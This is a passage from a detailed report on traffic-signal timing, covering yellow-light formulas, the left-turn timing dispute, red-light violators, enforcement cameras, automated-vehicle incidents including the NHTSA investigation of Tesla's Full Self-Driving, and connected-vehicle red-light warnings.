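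In other Arizona observations, only about 30 percent of stopping cars slowed at a roughly constant rate, although the formula also assumes constant braking.

At a Florida intersection with a 45 mph limit, drivers four seconds from the line were about equally likely to stop or go. Drivers there who were following another car were more likely to go than those in front. In a study of 1,086 vehicles at two intersections, each extra 1 mph of speed made drivers at the critical distance about 15 percent more likely to go.

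Lengthening the yellow reduces the number of drivers who enter on red. An extra second cut red-light violations by at least half at ten Texas intersections, as long as the yellow did not exceed 5.5 seconds, and by 36 percent at two in Pennsylvania. The effect on crashes is much less clear. At five intersections where agencies added a second of yellow, right-angle crashes rose by 7.6 percent, a change small enough to be due to chance. Most of the violations that a longer yellow eliminates probably occur just after the red begins, before cross traffic has moved far, so a large drop in violations may not prevent many crashes.

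FHWA warns that drivers may treat a very long yellow as extra green and run the red deliberately. Cesme and colleagues found that this belief is common among traffic engineers, but that studies haven't settled whether it is true.

### The dispute over left turns

The standard formula assumes that a driver who keeps going holds a steady speed. A driver turning left must slow down and so takes longer to reach the line. Earlier guidance nevertheless used a lower constant speed for left turns. The Drive's *It Turns Out Yellow Traffic Lights May Not Be Long Enough* reports that engineers had been advised to subtract 5 mph from the approach speed. For traffic approaching at 45 mph, this shortens the yellow from 4.3 to 3.9 seconds.

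Mats Järlström developed an alternative while studying camera enforcement of right turns. His extended equation starts with a driver exactly one stopping distance from the line when the yellow begins:

1. She reacts for *t* seconds at her approach speed, *v*.
2. She then brakes at rate *a* to her turning speed, *u*, which takes (*v* − *u*) ÷ *a* seconds.
3. The remaining distance is the distance she would need to stop from her turning speed, *u*² ÷ 2*a*. Covering it at speed *u* takes *u* ÷ 2*a* seconds.

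The yellow must therefore last at least

*Y* = *t* + (*v* − *u*) ÷ *a* + *u* ÷ 2*a*.

For a driver slowing from 45 to 20 mph (29.3 feet per second), this gives 1 + 3.67 + 1.47 = 6.1 seconds. Brenneis points out in *New ITE guidelines for yellow light timing* that if the turning speed equals the approach speed, the middle term disappears, leaving the 1960 formula.

ITE adopted the equation in early 2020 and recommended it for left turns, but made no separate recommendation for right turns, the movement Järlström had studied. At 50 mph, the equation gives a yellow of 6.9 seconds, longer than the six-second maximum the federal manual advises. A committee of AASHTO, the association of state highway officials, asked ITE to withdraw the guidelines and told states to wait for more research. Alan Davis, Georgia's state traffic engineer, objected that nobody had peer-reviewed the new element. In December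 2023, ITE said it would revise its recommendation once a multi-state research project neared completion.

The main objection is that drivers start slowing for a turn before they know the light will change. A driver who has already slowed needs less distance to stop, so the yellow can be timed for a shorter stopping distance. Jerome and colleagues tested this with connected-vehicle data from 262 left turns at four intersections in Ann Arbor, Michigan, all made by drivers with no queue in front of them.

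Those drivers began to slow before the point where the equation starts. They braked moderately and kept slowing into the middle of the intersection, and none held the constant speed up to the line that the equation assumes. Jerome and colleagues conclude that it overestimates the yellow but underestimates the red clearance, by about half a second in their calculations. Their own formula usually gives a yellow between the original and extended results.

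The study covers about 1 percent of the left turns recorded on one road in one city. To find drivers unaffected by queues, it excluded anyone who accelerated before the line, which favours drivers who brake smoothly and early. It also didn't select drivers by whether the light had just changed. It is therefore good evidence of how people normally approach a left turn, but weaker evidence of how the most hurried drivers respond to a yellow light.

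Jay Beeber had already answered the general objection in ITE's journal in 2020. He argued that a driver can lawfully stay at full speed until she is closer to the intersection than her stopping distance, and that the yellow should allow for this worst case. But his argument doesn't fully support 6.1 seconds. A driver who is 284 feet away at 45 mph can hold that speed for 109 feet, then brake at the standard rate and reach the line at 20 mph. This takes 5.3 seconds. The extended equation gives 0.8 seconds more because its driver brakes early and then covers the last 43 feet at 20 mph.

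Cesme and colleagues compare three other proposals, which give 3.4, 3.8 and 4.9 seconds for the same turn. These proposals are based on different assumptions about braking behaviour, and their results had not been tested in the field. The Ann Arbor data suggest that 6.1 seconds is too long for most drivers, but they don't justify using 3.4 seconds everywhere.

Brenneis quotes Järlström's claim that his equation solves the "driver indecision zone". The equation can remove a dilemma zone for turning drivers, but a longer yellow may widen the option zone for other drivers. If an agency also used a 6.1-second yellow for traffic going straight at 45 mph, those drivers would have an option zone of about 120 feet.

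### The driver behind

In an option zone, a driver can either stop safely or clear the intersection when the light turns yellow. This is convenient on an empty road, but a driver behind her can't tell from the yellow light which she will choose. If she stops, he has to stop too, which is dangerous if he has already decided to go and expects her to do the same.

Suppose two cars approach at 45 mph with 80 feet between them, a gap of 1.2 seconds. The lead driver brakes at 15 feet per second squared, which is firm but not an emergency stop. The following driver expected her to go, so he starts braking 1.5 seconds after she does. Even if he brakes equally hard, he needs 19 feet more than he has, and hits her car at about 15 mph. If he had started braking within 1.2 seconds, he would have stopped in time.

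If both drivers brake equally hard, the gap they need is the speed multiplied by the follower's delay. If the follower brakes more gently than the leader, he needs much more room. With a one-second delay and braking at 10 feet per second squared, he needs 139 feet, a gap of more than two seconds.

Changing the signal's timing has no proven effect on rear-end crashes. In the study of five intersections with an extra second of yellow, these crashes fell by 6.6 percent. They rose by 11.7 percent at 11 others, where agencies lengthened both the yellow and the red clearance. Neither change was statistically significant.

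### When the leading car is automated

An automated car that reacts quickly can stop in less distance, but that may give the driver behind less time to respond. If two human drivers each take one second to respond to the yellow, they start braking together and need no extra gap. If the leading car responds in 0.3 seconds and the human behind still takes one second, the follower stays at full speed for 0.7 seconds while the leader slows. At 45 mph, with equally hard braking, the follower needs an extra 46 feet of gap.

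The automated car can also stop comfortably from 238 feet, where a human with a one-second reaction time can't. If its software always stops when it can, it will sometimes stop when the driver behind expects it to go. A car with rear-facing sensors could avoid some of these conflicts by continuing when another vehicle is close behind and it can still enter the intersection legally.

*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how one open-source driving system, Autoware.Universe, responds to a yellow light. In 119 simulated runs, the system stopped every time the stop line was at least 1.93 seconds away at its current speed, and went every time the line was 1.64 seconds away or less.

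The published braking figures imply that the car was moving at only about 11 mph. At that speed, the standard formula says a comfortable stop is possible if the car is at least 1.8 seconds from the stop line, and the software switched from going to stopping at almost exactly that point. The software was much more consistent than human drivers, whose choices vary over several seconds of travel. A human driver following the car could still be surprised, because they wouldn't know where its software switches.

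The system also braked early. In 80 of its 98 stops, it began braking when a deceleration of less than 1 metre per second squared was enough to stop at the line, which gives a following driver plenty of warning. It still overshot the line every time, by 0.4 to 1.6 metres.

No car was following in this test, so it didn't measure the risk of a rear-end crash. Autoware.Universe also failed eight of the 14 driving tests in the study, and Liu and colleagues say it may not match commercial systems such as Waymo's. The results are therefore a poor guide to how robotaxis behave at 45 mph.

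### Choosing when to end the green

The federal manual prohibits varying the length of a signal's yellow from one cycle to the next within the same timing plan. An actuated signal can, however, adjust when the yellow begins. If detectors find a car in the indecision zone, the controller can extend the green until the car has left it.

Suppose one car is 200 feet from the intersection and another is 420 feet away, both travelling at 45 mph. The indecision zone runs from 152 to 327 feet. The nearer car leaves it in 0.7 seconds and the further one enters it in 1.4 seconds, so extending the green by one second means neither car is in the zone when the light turns yellow. If the second car is only 360 feet away, it enters before the first has left, and the green must last another 3.2 seconds for both to clear the zone.

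Pant and Cheng filmed traffic approaching an intersection in Middletown, Ohio, where the 85th-percentile speed was 55 mph. They found that extending or shortening the green by no more than about two seconds would generally keep a vehicle out of the dilemma zone. Their method predicts when each approaching car will be in the zone, then picks the smallest change that ends the green when no car is there.

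Traffic was light during the filming, which suits the method. On a busy road, cars enter the zone one after another, so there may be no suitable moment before the controller has to serve the cross street. Pant and Cheng also simulated several coordinated signals. Timings designed to let groups of cars pass through on successive greens left fewer vehicles in the zone than timings designed to minimise delay, and a combination of the two left the fewest. They measured vehicles caught in the zone, not crashes, and tested the coordinated system only in simulation.

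Another option is to warn drivers that the green is about to end. Ohio has used roadside signs that read "Prepare to Stop When Flashing" and begin to flash a few seconds before the yellow. An earlier University of Cincinnati study recommended against using them on straight approaches to high-speed intersections and favored a sign that flashes all the time. Cesme and colleagues cite a study in which a countdown timer at the signal appeared to increase the number of drivers who went through. Advance notice sent to cars by radio could have the same drawback if drivers use it to speed up.

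### Predicting who will stop

Green extension usually treats all drivers travelling at the same speed alike. A system that could predict whether each driver will stop might extend the green only when needed, or help an automated car prepare for the car in front to stop. *VISTA-DZ* proposes including individual driving style in the prediction, and argues that a car's speed and position when the yellow begins don't show how the driver's decision develops.

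*Driver Behavior Estimation at Signalized Intersections Using a Physics-Constrained Decision-Conditioned Autoregressive Transformer* (2026) presents a model that predicts both whether a driver will stop and her path and speed. For the study, 30 licensed drivers approached a real signal that turned yellow when they were between 12 and 79 metres away. The researchers recorded speed, position and acceleration, and the drivers' physical responses and reported stress. They chose combinations of speed and distance at which drivers tend to hesitate, which gives the model more of the difficult cases than ordinary traffic would. They also kept surrounding traffic from influencing the drivers, so the data can't show how a car close behind affects the decision to stop.

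## Drivers and vehicles that run the red light

A driver who keeps going at a yellow light when she should have stopped may become a red-light violator. A red-light violator is a driver who enters the intersection after the light has turned red, except to make a lawful turn on red.

Crashes involving red-light running killed 1,086 people in the United States in 2023 and injured more than 135,000, according to IIHS. About half of the dead were pedestrians, cyclists or people in other vehicles. FHWA's table lists 1,272 deaths for 2022, but FHWA compiled its figures separately, so the difference between the two totals is not a reliable measure of progress.

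### Four kinds of violator

Komol, Pinnow and colleagues (2020), in *A Review on Drivers' Red Light Running Behaviour Predictions and Technology Based*, divide the causes of red-light running into passive and deliberate ones. Passive causes, such as inexperience, bad weather and blocked views, lead drivers to run the light unintentionally. Deliberate causes include aggression, pressure from passengers and speeding to save time.

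How late the vehicle enters the intersection also matters for preventing crashes. The table splits violators into four kinds, with examples on a road where traffic moves at 45 mph.

| Kind of violator | Example | When the vehicle enters |
|---|---|---|
| Caught by short timing | The yellow lasts 3.5 seconds instead of the 4.3 the formula requires, and the driver is just too close to stop | Up to 0.8 seconds into the red |
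| Misjudges the yellow | The yellow lasts 4.3 seconds, but the driver decides to go from 360 feet away | About 1.2 seconds into the red |
| Inattentive | The driver is looking at a phone and never notices the light | At any time |
| Deliberate or fleeing | The driver speeds up to beat the light, crosses an empty road at night or is escaping the police | At any time |

A red clearance interval of a second or two holds cross traffic back while drivers of the first two kinds get through. It gives little protection against inattentive drivers. If a driver who hasn't noticed the signal arrives at a random moment during a 40-second red, she has a one in 20 chance of entering in the first two seconds.

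Other traffic limits late violations to some extent. Once a car has stopped at the line, drivers behind it cannot run the light without swerving around it. Late violators therefore tend to approach in an empty lane, often at full speed.

The number of red-light violations is a poor guide to crash risk. Komol and colleagues cite research in which taxi drivers were more likely than others to run red lights but had lower crash rates. Experienced drivers may run the light when they can see that the cross street is clear, whereas inattentive drivers run it regardless of cross traffic.

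### The view from the cross street

Shetty and colleagues model red-light violators from the perspective of a driver who has a green light. They use the intersection of Montrose Parkway and East Jefferson Street in North Bethesda, Maryland, where detectors recorded red-light violations from February 2019 to January 2020.

The northbound approach averaged 0.67 violations between 4:00 and 4:15 a.m. and 1.91 between noon and 12:15 p.m. The signal cycle lasts 150 seconds, so the light turns red six times in a quarter of an hour. Dividing by six gives a 0.11 chance of a violation at each change to red before dawn and 0.32 at noon.

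In the model, the violator drives north at 10 metres per second (22 mph) and the ego vehicle drives east. Their paths cross in a conflict zone that begins 16 metres past the ego vehicle's stop line. All approaches have a red light for three seconds before the ego vehicle's light turns green.

1. The violator reaches the conflict zone *s* seconds after the ego vehicle's light turns green. He needs 17 metres to clear it, including the length of his own car, so he occupies it for 1.7 seconds.
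2. The ego vehicle must travel 16 metres to reach the zone and 32 metres to clear it, again including its own length.
3. If the ego vehicle rolls over its stop line at a steady speed *v* just as the light turns green, the two cars are in the zone together when 16 ÷ (*s* + 1.7) < *v* ≤ 32 ÷ *s*.
4. If it is waiting at the line and pulls away with acceleration *a*, they are in the zone together when 32 ÷ (*s* + 1.7)² < *a* ≤ 64 ÷ *s*².

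| Violator reaches the zone | Speeds at which a rolling car conflicts | Accelerations at which a waiting car conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second after the green | 5.9 to 32 m/s (13 to 72 mph) | 4.4 to 64 m/s² |
| 3 seconds after | 3.4 to 10.7 m/s (8 to 24 mph) | 1.45 to 7.1 m/s² |
| 5 seconds after | 2.4 to 6.4 m/s (5 to 14 mph) | 0.7 to 2.6 m/s² |

Drivers usually pull away at 1 to 2 metres per second squared. A violator who arrives one second after the light turns green for a waiting car therefore passes safely in front of it, but conflicts with nearly any car that rolls through without stopping. A violator who arrives after three seconds conflicts with somewhat more than half of waiting cars, and one who arrives after five seconds conflicts with almost all of them.

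A driver who reaches a green light already moving has much less chance of avoiding a red-light runner than one who starts from rest. At 25 mph, even a driver who reacts quickly needs more than 23 metres to stop, and the conflict zone is only 16 metres past the stop line, so she has to see the violator before she reaches the line. A driver who pulls away from rest at 1.5 m/s² can stop short of the zone if she notices the violator within about three seconds of moving off, assuming she takes 1.5 seconds to react and brakes at 4 m/s². Looking both ways after the light turns green is therefore useful, unless a vehicle in the next lane blocks the view.

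### Testing the model against crashes

For a violator who arrives three seconds after the cross traffic's light turns green, the model multiplies the chance of a violation by the chance that a waiting car pulls away fast enough to be in the violator's path. This gives a conflict at roughly 18 percent of signal changes at noon and 6 percent before dawn. Shetty and colleagues estimate crashes using a ratio of 2,040 conflicts to one crash for traffic crossing at right angles.

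If noon conditions lasted 12 hours a day, these figures would imply about nine crashes a year from this single approach. That is hard to believe, because the San Francisco intersection with the most left-turn crashes had fewer than 1.5 of them a year.

The excess arises mainly because the detectors counted every violation. The 0.32 includes drivers who crossed the line a fraction of a second after the light changed, but the conflict calculation applies only to a car that reaches the zone six seconds after its own light turned red.

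Suppose the violator's stop line is 10 metres, or one second's drive, before the zone. Then a driver who enters in the first 1.7 seconds of red clears the zone before a cross-street car rolling through at 25 mph can reach it. A driver who enters in roughly the first five seconds passes ahead of a typical waiting car. If only one violation in 20 came after those five seconds (an invented share), the model would predict about one crash every two years, which is much more plausible.

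Shetty and colleagues assume that violations happen shortly after the light changes, and in a footnote they exclude later ones as malicious and rare. According to their own formulas, however, the later violations are the ones that endanger drivers pulling away from a queue. The camera photographs in Cesme and colleagues' review support this, since nearly all the right-angle crashes happened well into the red.

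The Maryland data also cast doubt on the idea that late violations are rare. Eastbound violations rose sharply between midnight and 6 a.m. Shetty and colleagues suggest that drivers felt safe because the cross street, which leads to a hospital, had little traffic during those hours. A driver who deliberately runs the light because the cross street looks empty has no reason to do so only in the first few seconds of red.

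In the model, a car is always present on the cross street when the signal changes. That is reasonable at noon but not at 4 a.m., which is a second reason the early-morning estimate is too high. The case of the rolling car is even rarer, because the car has to reach its stop line at speed just as the light turns green.

The model understates the danger in one respect, because it considers only the first car. Cars leave a queue about two seconds apart, and at 8 metres per second each takes two seconds to pass through the zone, so there is hardly any gap while the queue is moving. A driver who runs the light 15 seconds into the red at a busy junction is very likely to meet a car in the zone.

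Traffic violations of all kinds are involved in 32 percent of all crashes, according to NHTSA's crash typology. Shetty and colleagues suggest that their result might explain this share, but it can't, because they modelled only one kind of violation at one intersection.

### Detecting violators from the roadside

The simplest detection system combines a sensor at the stop line with the state of the signal. It can read that state from the conflict monitor, a device in the roadside cabinet that checks that conflicting movements never have green together. If a vehicle crosses the sensor while its light is red, the system records a violation. In a lane that allows right turns, it must also distinguish lawful turns on red from violations.

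This method produces good statistics but very late warnings, because the violator is already entering the intersection. A vehicle travelling at 10 metres per second would reach a conflict zone 10 metres away in one second.

To get more notice, the system needs a sensor further back that measures speed as well as position. Grembek and colleagues show images from a camera triggered by a fast vehicle approaching a red light. The system detected the vehicle at least two seconds before it entered the intersection. One example isn't enough to estimate how many violators such a system misses or how many lawful drivers it flags.

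Two seconds before the line, a driver may still be able to stop. From speed *v* she has a distance of 2*v* left, so she needs a steady deceleration of *v* ÷ 4. The result depends heavily on speed:

- At 45 mph (66 feet per second), she must brake at 16.5 feet per second squared, which is hard braking.
- At 25 mph (36.7 feet per second), she needs only 9.2, which is gentler than the 10 that engineers treat as comfortable.

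A car that is two seconds away at 45 mph and hasn't slowed will probably run the light, but at 25 mph the driver may just be about to brake normally. On slow streets, the system therefore has to either give more false alarms or wait longer and give less notice.

Statistical models can use more information, such as how the car has been slowing and whether it is following another. Komol and colleagues list ten studies that predicted red-light running, with accuracies mostly between 70 and 98 percent. The studies used data from different sources, including loops in the road and driving simulators, so their accuracies are not directly comparable.

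High accuracy can also be misleading because violations are rare. Suppose one approaching car in 100 will run the light. A system that never predicted a violation would be right 99 percent of the time but would catch no violators. A system that correctly classified 98 percent of both violators and other drivers would catch nearly all ten violators among 1,000 cars, but it would also flag about 20 drivers who were going to stop.

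Grembek and colleagues estimate that equipping an intersection with this kind of sensing and with broadcasts to vehicles costs $25,000 to $50,000, depending on the intersection's size and existing sensors.

### Holding the cross street at red

When a signal controller receives a warning that a car is about to run the light, it can keep every approach at red until the car has crossed. Drivers on the cross street need no equipment for this to work, because the controller delays their green.

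A warning that a driver will run the red light helps only if it reaches the controller before the cross street gets its green. The notice it gives adds to the time that red clearance already covers. With two seconds' notice, the controller can protect against a driver who enters up to three seconds into the red if the red clearance interval is one second, or up to five seconds if the interval is three.

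After that, the controller can't turn the green straight back to red, because drivers who have already started need a yellow, and the violator would have crossed by the time the yellow ended. A warning inside either the threatened vehicle or the violator's could still help.

False alarms matter less here than in an in-vehicle warning, because each one delays the cross street by only a couple of seconds. Permanently adding the same two seconds to the red clearance interval would cause more delay. At a two-phase signal with a 150-second cycle, it would take up four seconds, or 2.7 percent, of every cycle. Regular drivers might also learn to count on the extra time.

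### Red-light cameras

An enforcement camera photographs vehicles that cross the stop line after the light has turned red, and the owner or driver is fined by post. The fine can deter only drivers who choose whether to stop. A driver who would have tried to beat the yellow may stop instead, but one who hasn't seen the light doesn't think about the fine, and it probably won't deter one fleeing the police.

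Cameras also make some drivers stop when the driver behind expects them to go. In a 2005 FHWA evaluation of 132 intersections with cameras in seven communities, right-angle crashes fell by about 25 percent and rear-end crashes rose by about 15 percent. Right-angle crashes with injuries fell by about 16 percent, and rear-end crashes with injuries rose by about 24 percent.

The value of this trade-off depends on the site. An intersection with 10 right-angle and 20 rear-end crashes a year would go to 7.5 and 23, a slightly higher total. But right-angle crashes are usually worse, because one car hits the side of another, often at speed. Komol and colleagues cite a 2006 Florida study in which about 45 percent of right-angle crashes killed or injured someone, whereas rear-end crashes often cause minor injuries such as whiplash. FHWA's evaluation found a modest net benefit after weighting crashes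 by cost.

The results were less favourable in Houston, where voters ended the camera programme in 2010. The economists Justin Gallagher and Paul Fisher found that the cameras had changed the mix of crashes there, but found no evidence that they had reduced the total number of crashes or injuries. The two results are compatible if cameras help mainly at junctions where right-angle crashes are common and rear-end crashes are not.

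Grembek and colleagues report that collisions in Edmonton, Canada, fell by 12 percent over six years of strict enforcement against both speeding and red-light running. That figure doesn't separate the effect of red-light enforcement from that of speed enforcement.

### Automated vehicles hit by violators

A driver who runs a red light can still hit an automated vehicle that obeys every signal. In September 2016, a van hit one of Google's test cars in Mountain View, California. According to Grembek and colleagues, the van had entered the intersection six seconds after its signal turned red. Ordinary red clearance intervals are too short to protect cross traffic from a vehicle that enters that late.

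Grembek and colleagues write that the Google car could have avoided the crash with a two-second warning. The arithmetic supports this at moderate speeds. An automated car travelling at 25 mph that reacts in 0.83 seconds and brakes at 4 metres per second squared needs 25 metres to stop. If the warning comes two seconds before the van enters the intersection, and the van takes another second to reach the conflict zone, a car due there at the same moment is 34 metres away when it receives the warning and can stop about 9 metres short.

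If the only sensor were at the stop line, the car would get one second's notice when it was 11 metres from the zone, and it would travel nine metres before its brakes came on.

Companies testing automated vehicles in California reported 66 crashes between October 2014 and April 2018, 58 of them near intersections. Grembek and colleagues don't say how many involved a red-light violator, so the figure doesn't show who was at fault.

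A vehicle that enters on red with good reason can pose the same problem for a car with a green light as a violator does. In August 2023 a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, entered a San Francisco intersection on green and collided with a fire engine on its way to an emergency. Cruise said that buildings at the corner had hidden the fire engine until it was close, and that the fire engine had moved into the oncoming lane to get past the red light. The taxi braked but could not stop in time, and its passenger was taken to hospital.

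### Tesla's Full Self-Driving

Despite its name, Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a driver-assistance system. It steers, accelerates and brakes, but Tesla classes it as Level 2 on the standard scale of automation, so a human driver must pay attention throughout. The driver also remains responsible for obeying traffic law. When a car runs a red light with FSD switched on, both the software and the driver have failed to prevent it.

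NHTSA opened an investigation, PE25012, in October 2025 after reports that cars using FSD had broken traffic laws. The investigation covers about 2.88 million vehicles, according to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025). The agency had 58 reports, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people, with no deaths. Many of the reports involved errors other than running red lights, such as driving into an oncoming lane or going straight ahead from a turn-only lane.

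Eighteen complaints and one media report described cars that failed to stop or stay stopped at a red light, or that misread the signal. Tesla filed six further reports, under a federal crash-reporting order, in which a car entered an intersection on red and collided with other vehicles. Four of those crashes caused injuries. Several incidents happened at the same intersection in Joppa, Maryland, which suggested that the fault was repeatable. NHTSA understands that Tesla has since dealt with the problem there.

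In at least some of the incidents, the car stopped completely and then drove into the intersection while the light was still red. A driver who has watched the car stop correctly may relax then, but an alert driver has a good chance of preventing a crash. If the car pulls away at 1.5 metres per second squared and the driver takes 1.5 seconds to react, the car has moved less than two metres when she hits the brake, and it stops a little over two metres from where it started.

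The driver has less time if the car approaches a red light without slowing down. At 45 mph, comfortable braking has to begin 218 feet from the stop line, and very hard braking, at 25 feet per second squared, has to begin at 87 feet. The car travels between those two points in about two seconds. If the driver needs 1.5 seconds to react, she has only about half a second to decide that something is wrong. NHTSA is examining whether drivers get enough warning and time to intervene.

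### The Tesla investigation in 2026

By December 2025 NHTSA had 62 complaints, 14 crash reports and four media reports. It listed them in a letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), which also extended the definition of the suspected defect to include signals and signs at railway crossings.

Under the letter, Tesla must provide a timeline for each crash, starting 30 seconds before the first violation, that covers what the software perceived and planned to do, what it showed the driver and what the driver did. This should help to show whether the software misread the red light or recognised it and proceeded anyway. 新浪网's *288万辆特斯拉被调查* (2026), an article on a Chinese news portal, reports that investigators had already attributed the incidents in which the car first came to a full stop to a wrong decision rather than a failure to see the light. That conclusion isn't in NHTSA's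 opening document, and some complaints allege that the car displayed the wrong signal.

The letter also asks how many miles drivers have covered with FSD engaged, because 80 reports are hard to interpret without a measure of use. Tesla has announced a worldwide total of more than 10 billion miles by May 2026, according to 新浪网. But many of those miles were probably on motorways without traffic lights, and complaints capture only some of the violations. To calculate how often the system runs a red light, investigators would need to know how many red lights it has encountered.

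Tesla's answers were due on 19 January 2026. It asked for more time, partly because it still had 8,313 records to check by hand and could process about 300 a day. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026) moved most of the deadlines to 23 February. The agency then gave Tesla until 9 March for vehicle data and video, 13 April for its tests and software changes, and 17 April for the last of its accounts of individual crashes.

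新浪网 reported that in early September 2026 the investigation was still a preliminary evaluation, the first formal stage, and NHTSA had not sought a recall. An investigation into how FSD performs in poor visibility moved to the next stage, an engineering analysis, in March. Electrek lists that as a separate case, so the move does not bear on the red-light allegations.

### Driverless taxis that ran red lights

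Driverless taxis have no one at the wheel to correct a mistake, though they may have remote staff who can advise the software. In January 2024, a driverless Waymo taxi in San Francisco ran a red light after its software requested help from a remote worker, who missed the red light and told the taxi to proceed. A moped rider on the cross street lost control and fell, but the two vehicles didn't touch.

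In June 2024 police in Phoenix stopped a Waymo taxi that had driven into an oncoming lane. According to the police dispatch record, it had also gone through a red light. Waymo blamed inconsistent signs at roadworks.

These incidents show that driverless cars can run red lights, but not how often they do. They also cannot be compared directly with the reports about Tesla, because those come largely from owners who were in the driver's seat, while the public learns of a driverless taxi's errors mainly from passengers, bystanders, police and the company.

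## Which conflicts connected-vehicle warnings are built to address

If a driver hasn't noticed a red light, a connected-vehicle system can alert her a few seconds before she reaches the stop line, when she may still be able to stop. Engineers have designed similar warnings for several other conflicts at signals. The warnings use SPaT and MAP messages, which describe an intersection's lights and lanes, and basic safety messages, in which equipped vehicles broadcast their position, speed, heading and braking.

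| Conflict | Application | Message it relies on | Who needs equipment | What it leaves uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right turn on red | None designed for it | None, though SPaT would show whether the cross street has green | Not applicable | Cross traffic, cyclists and pedestrians |
| Turn across a crosswalk | Pedestrian-in-crosswalk warning | Roadside message that someone is on the crosswalk | The turning vehicle and the intersection, with a pedestrian detector | People the detector misses or who are about to step off the kerb |
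| Left turn across oncoming traffic | Left-turn assist | Basic safety message from the oncoming vehicle | Both vehicles | Oncoming vehicles without a radio; pedestrians at the end of the turn |
| Decision at yellow | Red Light Violation Warning (RLVW) | SPaT and MAP | The approaching vehicle and the intersection | A rear-end crash with the driver behind |
| Red-light violator: warning the violator | RLVW | SPaT and MAP | The violator and the intersection | Violators without a radio or who ignore the warning |
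| Red-light violator: warning the cross street | Intersection Movement Assist (IMA) | Basic safety message from the violator | Both vehicles | Violators without a radio; pedestrians in the violator's path |
| Car turning right in front of a bus | Warning to the bus driver | Basic safety message from the car | The car and the bus | Cars without a radio; cyclists |
| Road user hidden in a blind zone | Roadside collision-avoidance message | Message based on the intersection's own sensors | The receiving vehicle and the intersection, with sensors | Anyone the sensors miss |

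The bus conflict occurs when a car overtakes a bus waiting at a stop just before the intersection, then turns right in front of it as the bus pulls away.

The roadside collision-avoidance message is the least developed entry. SAE International, the standards body for vehicle engineers, defines a format for it in its message dictionary, J2735, but the format doesn't specify which stretches of road the sensors should cover or when the intersection should send the message.

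None of these applications is meant for right turns on red, and one early system was deliberately designed to exclude them. *Cooperative Intersection Collision Avoidance System Limited to Stop Sign and Traffic Signal* (Maile, Masselink and colleagues, 2008) describes CICAS-V, a prototype that warned drivers who were about to run a red light or a stop sign. It gave no warning below a minimum speed, because drivers often roll slowly over the line to turn right and the alerts would have annoyed them.

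The later *Red Light Violation Warning (RLVW) Application Vehicle System High-level System Requirements* (2021), from the carmakers' research partnership CAMP, requires the full warning only for vehicles going straight. It lets carmakers decide what warning, if any, turning vehicles get. A driver who rolls through a right turn on red while looking left for a gap may get no warning about a pedestrian on the right. Intersection Movement Assist (IMA) might alert the driver to an equipped car coming from the left, but it can't detect pedestrians.

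### How a red light violation warning works

RLVW is the most fully specified of these applications. CVRIA's *Red Light Violation Warning*, an entry in a national reference architecture for connected vehicles, notes that the same method could warn drivers at railway crossings. In CAMP's version, the vehicle repeats the following steps as it approaches the intersection.

1. It receives a SPaT message ten times a second and a MAP message once a second. It checks that both are genuine and describe the same intersection.
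2. It compares its own position with the lanes in the MAP message to find which lane it is in. The MAP message also links that lane to the lights that control it.
3. It divides its distance from the stop line by its speed to predict when it will arrive.
4. It works out how long remains until red. During green, this is the rest of the green plus the yellow. During yellow, it is the rest of the yellow.
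5. If the vehicle will cross the line before the red, it gives no warning.
6. Otherwise it calculates the critical stopping distance, the shortest distance in which the driver can react and stop safely. It must warn her before she gets that close, unless she is already slowing down.

Suppose a driver is 400 feet from the stop line at 45 mph, or 66 feet per second. The SPaT message shows that her light will turn yellow in 1 second and red in 5.3 seconds. At that speed, she will reach the line in 6.1 seconds, 0.8 seconds after the light turns red.

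CAMP assumes the driver takes one second to react and then brakes at 0.4 g, or 12.9 feet per second squared. Her critical stopping distance is therefore 235 feet, or 71.7 metres. She will reach that distance in 2.5 seconds, 1.5 seconds into the yellow. If the system needs 0.3 seconds (an invented figure) to process the messages and sound the alert, it has 2.2 seconds to detect whether she brakes on her own.

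A driver who is 340 feet away at the same moment will cross the line 0.15 seconds before the red, so the basic version gives no warning. CAMP also allows a stricter version, which warns drivers who won't clear the whole intersection before the red. On an 80-foot street, this driver would still be crossing 1.4 seconds into the red, so the stricter version would warn her even though she would be breaking no law in most states.

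A carmaker can also link the warning to automatic braking, or add a notice that the light is about to turn yellow, though some drivers may speed up when they see that notice.

### Warning early or late

A driver who hasn't seen the light needs an early warning, but one who has seen it and is about to brake doesn't need any. The system can't distinguish between them until the second driver brakes.

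The table shows how hard a driver at 45 mph must brake to stop at the line, depending on where she gets the warning and how quickly she reacts. An attentive driver who slows at a comfortable 10 feet per second squared would start braking 218 feet from the line.

| Distance from the line at the warning | Braking needed, 1 s reaction | Braking needed, 1.5 s reaction | Would an attentive driver already be braking? |
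|---|---|---|---|
| 350 ft | 7.7 ft/s² | 8.7 ft/s² | No |
| 235 ft | 12.9 ft/s² | 16.0 ft/s² | No |
| 180 ft | 19.1 ft/s² | 26.9 ft/s² | Yes |

Even at CAMP's critical stopping distance of 235 feet, the warning comes a quarter of a second before an attentive driver needs to brake. Many people would get an alert just as they were about to slow down. Delaying the warning until 180 feet avoids this, but a slow-reacting driver must then brake almost as hard as a dry road allows, and the car behind may hit theirs.

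Maile and colleagues distinguish a false positive, where there was objectively no reason to warn, from a nuisance alert, which comes at an appropriate time but seems unnecessary to the driver. Both matter because people tend to ignore or switch off a system that bothers them. CAMP requires carmakers to let owners opt out of RLVW altogether.

CICAS-V used a single late warning and was designed to allow some drivers to stop a little past the line, as long as they stopped short of cross traffic. If the conflict zone begins 20 feet beyond the line, a driver warned 180 feet before the line who reacts in one second needs to brake at 16.3 feet per second squared instead of 19.1. But the nearest crosswalk is usually in those 20 feet, so this allowance protects vehicle occupants better than pedestrians.

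The prototype also treated any driver who was braking as attentive, to reduce nuisance alerts. For this and other reasons, some violators would get a late warning or none:

- A driver brakes lightly because of another car, then carries on through the red.
- A driver stops behind a truck that hides the signal, then follows the truck through.
- A driver changes lanes near the intersection, from one with a green light to one with a red.
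- A driver has just had a warning at the previous intersection, and the system is still suppressing new ones.

The truck example resembles the reports of Teslas that stopped at a red light and then pulled away. A warning designed to catch drivers who fail to slow down would probably miss those cars too.

### Warning the violator or the person in danger

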